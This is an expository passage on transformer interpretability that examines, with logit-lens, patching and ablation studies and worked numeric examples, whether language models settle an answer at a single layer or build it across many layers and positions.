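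The results are clearest on prompts where the model would otherwise have given the word with a probability of at least 0.8. When the model obeyed the instruction, the word's average probability under the logit lens peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22 at layer 27, the last layer. Without the instruction, the probability reached 0.93 on the same prompts. When the model disobeyed, the probability kept rising and ended at 0.86.

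These averages don't show how often the forbidden word ranked first at its peak. On prompts where it did, the displaced token was the factually correct answer, but the instruction forbade it. Scoring against an answer key that listed only "Paris" would count following the instruction as a failure.

In the last layer, when the model avoided the forbidden word, attention lowered the word's logit by 1.2 and the MLP raised it by 9.7. When the model produced the word, attention lowered the logit by 0.8 and the MLP raised it by 12.4. Most of the difference therefore came from the MLP, which raised the logit less when the model avoided the word.

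Patching shows how late the instruction can take effect. On 125 prompts where the model obeyed, the study replaced the last position's vector with the one from a run without the instruction. This raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 at layers 24 and 25, by 0.24 after layer 26, and by 0.38 after the last layer, where the increase is the average difference between the two runs.

The inserted vector came from a prompt without the instruction, so the remaining layers could only get the instruction from other positions. After a replacement at layer 25, the last two layers still removed at least four fifths of the 0.38 difference. Closure therefore fails even at layer 25, where the word's probability is near its peak.

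These figures come from a rerun reported in a corrected version of the paper. The original version applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer and reused altered states in the patching experiment. Both errors could have affected the evidence for a fall in the late layers.

### Letter counts that models encode but do not output

Models often miscount the letters in a word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. They gave Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

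The researchers trained linear probes to read the count from the models' vectors and tested them on new words. At the word's last token, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers. At the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer, their accuracy stayed below 80% in Qwen2.5-3B. The probes could still read the count when the model answered incorrectly.

To find where the answer went wrong, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track

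Δp = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

on about 100 wrongly answered prompts per model. They report the following average suppression by component, in percentage points:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The effects varied widely between prompts. Patching gave some further support, since restoring one late attention head's output from the original prompt reduced Qwen's preference for the correct count. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed similar patterns.

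However, Δp can grow even when the correct answer is gaining probability. If the probability of the correct count rises from 0.10 to 0.30 while that of the wrong one rises from 0.15 to 0.60, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.30, although the correct count has become three times as likely. Looking only at wrong answers can also make a general preference for "1" look like suppression of the correct answer. If Qwen's last layer promotes "1" on every prompt, it pushes against the correct answer when the count is 2 or 3 but towards it when the count is 1.

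Datta and colleagues used a trained probe to find the correct count, mostly at a different token from the one that produces the answer. They also don't show that the correct count ever ranked first under the logit lens. Their result is good evidence that a model can encode an answer without using it, but weaker evidence that an answer ranked first and then dropped.

### The counterexample and possible replies

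Models commonly output something else after the correct token has ranked first at some layer. In GPT-2 Small, 17% of leading correct tokens don't finish first, and the same happens on the questions behind Llama's drop in accuracy on SuperGPQA. Even one such case refutes the general claim that whenever the correct token ranks first at some layer, the model has decided there to output it.

A defender could reply that the model decided on one answer and then switched to another. But then knowing what it had decided would no longer tell us what it will output, which was the point of the claim. A defender could also reply that the early lead was a readout error and the model never had that answer. This keeps the premise that decisions persist but gives up the premise that the readout is accurate, so the inference still loses a premise.

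A better reply replaces the general claim with a statistical one. A researcher could say that in Qwen3-4B, on ordinary multiple-choice questions, the letter that leads at layer 25 is almost always the final answer. Displacement limits the scope of that claim without refuting it, since a rate measured on ordinary questions may not hold when the prompt contains misleading examples or an instruction to avoid the answer.

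### Answers that become readable only at the end

In the "plasma" example from *interpreting GPT*, the repeated word ranked low until the last few layers. nostalgebraist found this surprising because the preceding phrase, "when people say", was an exact repetition, so a rule as simple as "keep repeating" would have supplied the word much earlier.

In the column above the first occurrence of "plasma", the word itself kept an unusually high rank through the layers. nostalgebraist suggests that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but admits that this doesn't explain why "G" and "PT" were less well preserved in another passage.

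If this is right, attention may bring "plasma" to the last position only in the late layers. The post does not test this. One test would be to run the model on the same text with a different rare word, then use cells from that run to replace the middle-layer cells above the first occurrence of "plasma". This should change the output if the word has not yet reached the last position, but have no effect if the last position has already copied it in a form the lens doesn't show.

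In *Learning to Decide, Not to Reason*, Li and Chen (2026) found that answers become readable in the late layers on question-answering tasks. They trained a small add-on that modifies the residual stream at eight depths while the model's own weights stay fixed. On a set of difficult multiple-choice mathematics questions, the add-on raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 22.4% to 80.9% and shortened its median response from 3,685 tokens to 6.

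With or without the add-on, the answer was unreadable under the logit lens through the first two thirds of the network and became readable only in the last one to six layers. The add-on moved the point where the answer became readable by at most one layer, but it strengthened the answer's signal in those last layers by a factor of 3.4 in Qwen3.5-4B, 5.1 in Llama-3.2-3B and 6.4 in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

Li and Chen conclude that the add-on amplifies the answer in the late layers and doesn't write it earlier. The evidence supports amplification, but the add-on may also write the answer earlier in a form the logit lens can't detect. On 43 questions, the model answered correctly with the add-on but failed in all eight attempts without it, so the add-on probably does more than strengthen an answer the model already had. Activating it only at its earliest depths would show whether its early contributions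 are enough to change the answer.

### Late deciding or late translation?

When an answer becomes readable only in the last layers, the model may have worked it out there, or it may have had the answer earlier and used those layers to convert it into output coordinates. The second explanation is plausible because coordinates change between layers, but the lens readings look the same either way.

The layer-by-layer patching in *Semantic Gravity Wells* suggests a test. Take two prompts that line up token by token but have different answers, and choose a layer before either answer becomes readable. Then copy cells from one run into the other at that layer:

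| Cells copied from the other prompt | Late translation at the last position | Late deciding from other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last position | Output switches | Output stays the same |
| All positions except the last | Output stays the same | Output switches |

The results could also be mixed if only part of the necessary information has reached the last position. The results on the Dallas prompt and on Olmo's multiple-choice answers fit late translation, because patching the last position changed the output at layers before the answer became readable.

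However, as with the Dallas prompt, the output would also switch if the last position held only the information that later layers then used to retrieve the answer.

Arithmetic could help separate these cases, because "3 + 4" and "9 − 2" have the same answer but no number in common. A researcher could average the last position's vectors at one layer over many additions that equal 7, then subtract the same average for additions that equal 8. The researcher could then add this difference to the last position's vector in a subtraction whose answer is 8. If the output changed to 7, that would suggest that the layer represents answers in a form that addition and subtraction share. If the vectors contained only the numbers and the operation, the change would probably not carry over from addition to subtraction.

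The researcher would also need to show that removing the direction at its ordinary strength harms the answer. Otherwise, the result might show only that later layers respond to an inserted answer, as they did when *MicroLens* added the unembedding directions of capitals.

If the test showed late translation, the lens would lack fidelity in the layers before the answer became readable, and the emergence layer would come after the decision. If it showed late deciding, the lens might date the decision correctly, but the model would have few layers left to skip. In either case, late arrival doesn't show that a token can rank first without the model having decided on it.

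### Changing confidence without changing the order

The last layers can also change the probabilities without changing the ranking. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how some neurons in the last MLP do this. These "entropy neurons" have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits.

Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation. The unembedding maps a few directions in the residual stream, about a dozen of 768 in GPT-2 Small, to almost nothing. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions, which makes the residual vector longer without directly favouring any token. The normalisation then scales the whole vector back to a standard size, which shrinks the parts that determine the logits.

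For example, suppose the vector is (4, 3, 0), and the unembedding takes A's logit from the first entry and B's from the second, and ignores the third. If the normalisation scales every vector to length 10, the logits are 8 and 6, and A has a probability of 0.88. Now an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third entry. The vector's length before normalisation rises from 5 to 13, so the logits fall to 3.1 and 2.3. A still ranks first, but its probability drops to 0.68.

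Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing individual neurons at their average activation, once letting the normalisation scale change in response and once holding it constant. In GPT-2 Small, holding the scale constant made no significant difference to the effect of fixing 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect of fixing six entropy neurons. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2, fixing these neurons changed the spread of the distribution but rarely its top token.

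The neurons seem to let the model hedge. When a text repeats itself, they reduce the model's confidence in the predicted continuation, which limits the penalty if the repetition stops. Lower confidence improves the model's predictions when its top token is wrong and worsens them when it is right.

Some adjustments of confidence change the order of the tokens. Stolfo and colleagues also describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "the", and "the" is a thousand times as common. A neuron that adds 0.1 times the natural logarithm of each token's frequency to its logit raises "the" by 0.69 relative to "Paris", which puts "the" ahead.

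A change that preserves the ranking can still alter sampled outputs. In the three-entry example, ranking and persistence both hold, but A's probability falls by 0.20. With the same random draws, about one output in five therefore changes from A to B.

Such changes can also distort measures of suppression. If a wrong answer leads the correct one by one logit and there are no other tokens, Δp is 0.46. Doubling both logits raises it to 0.76 without changing the order. Part of the late rise in Δp on the counting task could therefore come from growing confidence. The component figures in *Semantic Gravity Wells* are calculated with the final normalisation held fixed, so they leave out any effect a component has on the forbidden word by changing the vector's length.

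### Using late changes to choose an answer

DoLa, a decoding method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that late increases in probability point to factual answers. It compares the final distribution q_L with the distribution q_P that the logit lens reads from an earlier layer. From a set of candidate layers, it picks the one whose distribution differs most from the final one. Each sufficiently probable token x then gets the score

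score(x) = log [ q_L(x) / q_P(x) ].

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.30 at the earlier layer to 0.45 at the final layer, while that of "Canberra" rises from 0.05 to 0.35. Greedy decoding picks "Sydney", but DoLa picks "Canberra" because its probability has increased sevenfold, compared with 1.5 times for "Sydney".

In the experiments with misleading examples, DoLa's rule would favour the false label, because that label gains probability in the late layers while the correct one loses it. A late gain in probability therefore doesn't always indicate that an answer is true.

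Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. They corrected an error in the original evaluation, which had treated the scores as log-probabilities without normalising them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of questions where the model preferred the right answer changed as follows:

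| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The four remaining models showed no change. These results use the best settings for each model, which favours DoLa. On FACTOR, where models choose between true and false continuations of news text, Llama 7B improved from 58% to 63%, Pythia fell from 51% to 48%, and no other model changed by more than one point. The paper reports similarly uneven results for two other steering methods, which build on activation patching, tested on up to 36 models.

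Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa often fails because factual knowledge doesn't emerge as gradually as the method assumes. On TruthfulQA, the average probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then began to rise sharply at the same layer, so an earlier layer offers little information for telling them apart. The layer where a correct answer becomes readable may be where the model starts to promote candidate answers, whether or not it has settled on the correct one.

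## Answers built up across many layers and token positions

Every layer below layer 30 has already added to the vector, and every layer above it will add more. The model may therefore build its answer across many layers rather than decide it at layer 30, which may only be where the total first ranks "Paris" top.

### The lead as a sum of contributions

The last cell in a column is the embedding e plus the output c_k of every layer k. Write u_A and u_B for the unembedding rows of tokens A and B, and σ for the number by which the final normalisation divides the vector. If we fold the normalisation's learned weights into the unembedding and ignore any bias, A's final lead over B is

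lead = (1/σ) (u_A − u_B) · (e + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_L).

Changing one layer's output also changes σ. But if we hold σ at its value in the ordinary run, the lead is an exact sum with one term per layer, (u_A − u_B) · c_k / σ. This term, the layer's direct contribution, is how much the lead would fall if that layer's output were zero while σ and all the other outputs stayed the same.

Imagine a five-layer model that chooses between A and B, with an embedding that favours neither:

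| Layer | Direct contribution to A's lead | Lead so far | Final lead without this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | +2.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | +2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Answer A first ranks top at layer 2, loses the lead at layer 4 and regains it at layer 5. Removing either layer 2 or layer 5 makes answer B rank top instead. The emergence layer is 2, but the answer depends on both layers 2 and 5.

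Reordering the same five numbers can change the emergence layer, but the final lead is always 1.5. In the order +2.5, +2, +0.5, −1.5, −2, A leads from layer 1 onwards. In the order −2, −1.5, +0.5, +2, +2.5, A leads only at layer 5. Of the 120 possible orders, 72 begin with a positive number and so put A ahead at layer 1.

The attention part of each term can also be split by position, because the attention output at the last position is a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it attends to. For example, layer 2's +2.5 might consist of +1.8 from "France", +0.4 from "capital" and +0.3 from the layer's MLP.

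The example leaves out that each layer computes its output from the stream that earlier layers have built. Without layer 2, layers 3 to 5 would receive a different vector, and they might no longer contribute +0.5, −1.5 and +2.

### How later layers respond to a missing one

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this response in a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. At the last position, they compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the total drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

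For most prompts and layers, the total drop was smaller than the direct contribution because later layers changed their own contributions, which made up for the loss. Without this change, the drop should be at least as large, since a replacement can also disrupt later layers that rely on the original output.

Later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, after the researchers replaced the attention output at layer 18, attention at layer 20 contributed much more to the same token than in the ordinary run. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's score also lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. At layer 23, the size of the direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in the size of the response.

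In the five-layer example, removing layer 2 takes 2.5 from A's lead and leaves A behind by 1. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, or 1.75, A still wins by 0.75. Removing layer 5 leaves A behind by 0.5, and no later layer exists to compensate. A removal test would therefore make layer 5 look necessary and layer 2 look dispensable, although layer 2 contributed more with all layers in place.

The 70% figure is an average for whole layers in one model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, on general text. They defined

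self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. The average amount of self-repair is therefore a poor guide to what happens on any one prompt.

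### Repair that cannot save an answer

Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number σ′ and all the remaining logits grow in size:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × old logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct contribution.

If the old logit is 15, the lost contribution is 0.5 and the ratio σ/σ′ is only 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

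This kind of repair changes the size of a logit but not which token ranks first. Suppose B has a logit of 14.8 and the head contributed nothing to it. Removing the head leaves A at 14.5. The repair then multiplies both logits by 1.02, which raises A to 14.79 and B to 15.10, so B still takes the lead. Studies that report self-repair in logits may therefore overstate how well the answer survives the removal.

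Removing a component can also lower a token's score by less than the component added, because a later subtraction disappears with it. Suppose one component adds x to the score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. Removing the first component then lowers the score by only 0.3x, even though no other component has made up the difference.

Rushing and Nanda traced part of this effect to small sets of neurons. In Llama 7B, the neuron in the last MLP that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons that compensated usually varied with the prompt.

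### Was the layer needed?

A layer can supply the answer in an ordinary run even if the model did not need that layer, because another might have supplied the answer in its absence. Similarly, the mains power the lights even if a backup generator would start during a power cut. Layer 18, for example, may supply most of the lead for "baseball", while layer 20 would supply it if layer 18 did not. McGrath and colleagues ask which of the two layers is then responsible, and suggest that formal theories of actual causation could help.

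Compensation makes null results hard to interpret, and it also means that a large contribution from layer 18 doesn't show that the answer depended on that layer. Researchers could remove layers 18 and 20 together. If the model gives the same answer when either layer is removed alone but not when both are, then either layer can do the job, and anyone who claims that the model decided at layer 18 needs to explain why they exclude layer 20.

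Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible reason for such backups. Under this hypothesis, each layer improves on a running guess, and several heads can perform the same step. The first of these heads performs it, and its output keeps later ones from repeating it. In a task where the model has to repeat the right name, the backup heads also performed the step when they were given the residual stream from before the usual heads as input.

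The hypothesis is speculative, and Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against it. For instance, they have not noticed later heads compensating for the loss of induction heads, the heads that continue repeated patterns. The hypothesis probably describes some steps better than others. Where it holds, the layer that performs a step in one run is only the first of several that could have performed it.

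### Layers that oppose their neighbours in ordinary runs

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers also counteract one another in undamaged networks. The earlier evidence came from damaged networks, where compensation could be a reaction to conditions that never arise in normal use. They computed the cosine similarity between the outputs of each pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had an average similarity of around −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers farther apart did not generally oppose each other.

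If two outputs have the same length and a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels one fifth of the first. This cancellation was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had appeared by 21%, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

To test whether one layer's output causes the next layer's opposition, the researchers scaled that output from zero to twice its normal size in the next layer's input. The opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the output. Among the strongest directions in the first layer's output, the next layer tended to cancel some almost completely and reinforce others by about half.

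Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might leave only "million". They did not test this explanation. The measurements cover whole vectors, so they don't show individual candidate answers being written and then removed.

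If the explanation is right, a token that ranks top early could be a candidate that the next layer routinely removes. But the explanation could not account for the tokens that lose the top rank in GPT-2, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families without this pattern.

### Deleting and swapping layers

If the final vector were a sum of fixed layer outputs, swapping two layers would leave it unchanged, while deleting one would subtract that layer's output. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers one at a time and, separately, swapped neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They measured the effects on a million tokens of text.

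Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of the originals' prediction accuracy. That range evidently excludes changes to the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping layers did less harm than deleting them.

The middle layers therefore behave somewhat like terms in a sum, and swapping two of them can have the same effect as the reordering in the five-layer example. If the layer that puts "Paris" ahead moves one place up, the emergence layer moves with it, and the model's answer often stays the same. Lad and colleagues did not track emergence layers, so this is inferred from how well the model's outputs were preserved after the swaps.

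The comparison is limited because ordinary text contains many easy tokens, whereas removing one middle layer can ruin short arithmetic, as the pruning experiments on Llama showed. Swapping layers also gives each one an input it would not normally see, which changes its output. Most swaps are harmless, but this shows only that these changes usually matter little.

Lad and colleagues explain the robustness by comparing the network to an ensemble, in which many shallow paths contribute to the output. In one test, they trained probes to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "ing". They used 32 of the most active neurons that raise or lower particular tokens' scores. Groups of neurons predicted the ending better than single neurons did, and sometimes better than the model's own top token. This shows that relevant information is spread over many neurons, although a probe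 can't show how much each one affects the output.

Neurons that promote particular tokens became common about midway through the network and peaked at around 85% of its depth. Neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them in the last layers. Lad and colleagues use this pattern to divide the process into four stages, but say the stages overlap and individual tokens may be processed differently.

### Do harder questions take more layers?

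The additive picture fits the second half of the network best. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that layers in this half depend little on one another. In Llama 3.1 70B, it also found that the size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream dropped sharply near the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. At about the same depth as the drop, layer outputs switched from partly opposing the stream to reinforcing it, and the logit lens's predictions began to approach the model's final distribution. An answer that becomes readable in the second half therefore does so during a long series of small additions.

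Low dependence between layers is compatible with the strong compensation at layer 23 of Chinchilla, well into the model's second half, because the first is measured on whole vectors and the second on one token's score. For example, a layer whose output has length 10 could respond to a removal by changing only 1 unit, or 10% of its length. If that change lies along the row for "baseball", it could still restore much of the token's score.

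If a model settled each answer as soon as it had worked it out, harder questions should use later layers. To check this, the study computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e_ℓ on later computations:

d = Σ_ℓ ℓ · e_ℓ / Σ_ℓ e_ℓ

For three layers with effects 1, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the third effect rises to 5, the score becomes 2.5. The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and across questions that required different numbers of linked facts. This result and the fixed depth at which Qwen3-4B's letters settle suggest that processing follows a roughly fixed schedule.

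The test used only 20 examples per level. It measured effects on later token positions, so it could miss extra work in the upper layers that affects only the current token. The model can also spread its work on a difficult mathematics problem over a longer written solution, so it may not need deeper computation for any one token. Models that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so a transformer can adapt its depth to the problem.

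The study also fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar steps over more layers. A step that takes one layer in the small model may therefore have no single corresponding layer in the large one.

### An answer drawn from two positions

A factual answer can also depend on computation at several token positions. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple". They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier tokens, across nine neighbouring layers at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J.

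Blocking attention from the last position to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to first gather what the prompt asks for, then information about the subject.

Meanwhile, facts about the subject build up at its last token. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens there and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share approached 50% in the upper layers, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's token embeddings. After "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of ten consecutive attention or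 MLP layers to zero showed that the early MLPs added most of these associations.

The question comes after the subject in this prompt, so the cells above "Beats Music" are identical whether the prompt continues "is owned by" or "was founded by". Even if "Apple" ranked first there, it could not be the model's answer, because the question had not yet appeared. Only attention at the last position combines the subject's column with the words that specify the question. In about 70% of the predictions, the study found attention heads extracting the attribute at this stage.

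These experiments used only prompts that the models answered correctly, and blocking several layers at once locates a transfer only approximately. A 60% drop leaves 40% of the original probability, so some of the information probably arrives in other layers or through other positions. But closure evidently fails until the last position has received enough information from the subject's column.

### Planning a word before it is due

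When a model writes several tokens, the computation behind a word may happen at a much earlier token position. Patrawala and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues as showing that a model can use newline tokens to plan upcoming tokens. The results from Patrawala and colleagues are compatible with this, since newlines had some of the highest rates of opposition between neighbouring layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline averaged 12.4 instances of opposition, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". But a high rate might reflect other uses of context, so it is only weak evidence of planning.

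Rhyme is a useful case because the last word of a line constrains the words before it. Suppose a couplet's first line ends in "light", and cells at the line break already favour "night" as the end of the second line. The model then writes six words before it reaches the rhyme, where the lens might first rank "night" top at layer 30. This would show when the last stage of the process happened, but the earlier cells could have influenced both the rhyme and the six words before it.

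Researchers need to edit the model's activations to test whether it plans to end the line with "night", because being able to read "night" at the line break wouldn't show that the model uses it, just as being able to read "Texas" doesn't. They can weaken the direction for "night" at the line break, or replace it with the direction for "bright", and let the model write the line. If the new line ends in "bright" and its earlier words lead up to that ending, the edited cell influenced the whole line. The same edit at another position serves as a control.

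Even a successful edit would not make the ending certain at the line break. The plan would influence the ending, but sampling could still produce an unlikely word along the way that made "night" unsuitable.

### Could a distributed process still switch at one layer?

Even when many components contribute to an answer, the choice between two candidates, A and B, can in principle take effect at a single layer. Suppose ten components each add 0.3 to an internal quantity x, and a later layer adds 4 to A's lead if x exceeds 2.5 and subtracts 4 if it doesn't. With all ten components, x is 3 and A wins. Removing any one leaves x at 2.7 and A still wins, but removing two lowers x to 2.4 and B wins.

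Evidence that layers share the work therefore counts against the claim that one layer produces the answer by itself, but the answer could still settle at a particular layer. There is some evidence of abrupt changes in real models, such as the handoff between layers 21 and 22 in *MicroLens* and the jump at layer 25 in Qwen3-4B. However, the handoff shows which column controls the answer, and the jump shows when a letter becomes readable. Either could happen at a different layer from the choice between answers.

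Ranks can make a gradual process look sharp. If every layer adds 0.2 to the correct token's lead over the best alternative, the layer that takes the lead from −0.1 to +0.1 changes the top token, although it adds no more than any other layer. Averaging over prompts can hide sharp changes. If the lead jumps at layer 20 on some prompts, at 21 on others, and so on up to 30, the average rises smoothly. Evidence for a sharp transition should therefore come from the size of the lead on individual prompts.

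It should also show that the later layers respond differently after the transition. In the five-layer sum, subtracting 1.6 from A's lead makes B win by 0.1 whether the subtraction comes after layer 1 or layer 4, because a plain sum is equally sensitive to a change at any layer. In the threshold example, lowering x by 0.6 reverses the answer before the threshold layer and has no effect afterwards. This drop in sensitivity would be a better sign of a decision than the token reaching the top rank.

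The test should cover every position, because later attention can restore what an edit removes from the last one. Researchers could take two prompts that line up token by token, mix their cells in varying proportions after layer ℓ, and follow the result through the later layers. The experiment that mixed two countries' embeddings in Sonnet 4.5 had a similar design but concerned an input word rather than an answer.

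If an answer settles in a sharp transition, the later cells should vary smoothly with the mixture up to one layer, then fall into two groups from the next layer on, one for each answer. The transition should occur at the same layer with different readouts and different pairs of prompts. If the two groups separate gradually over twenty layers, the answer still settles, but not at any single layer.
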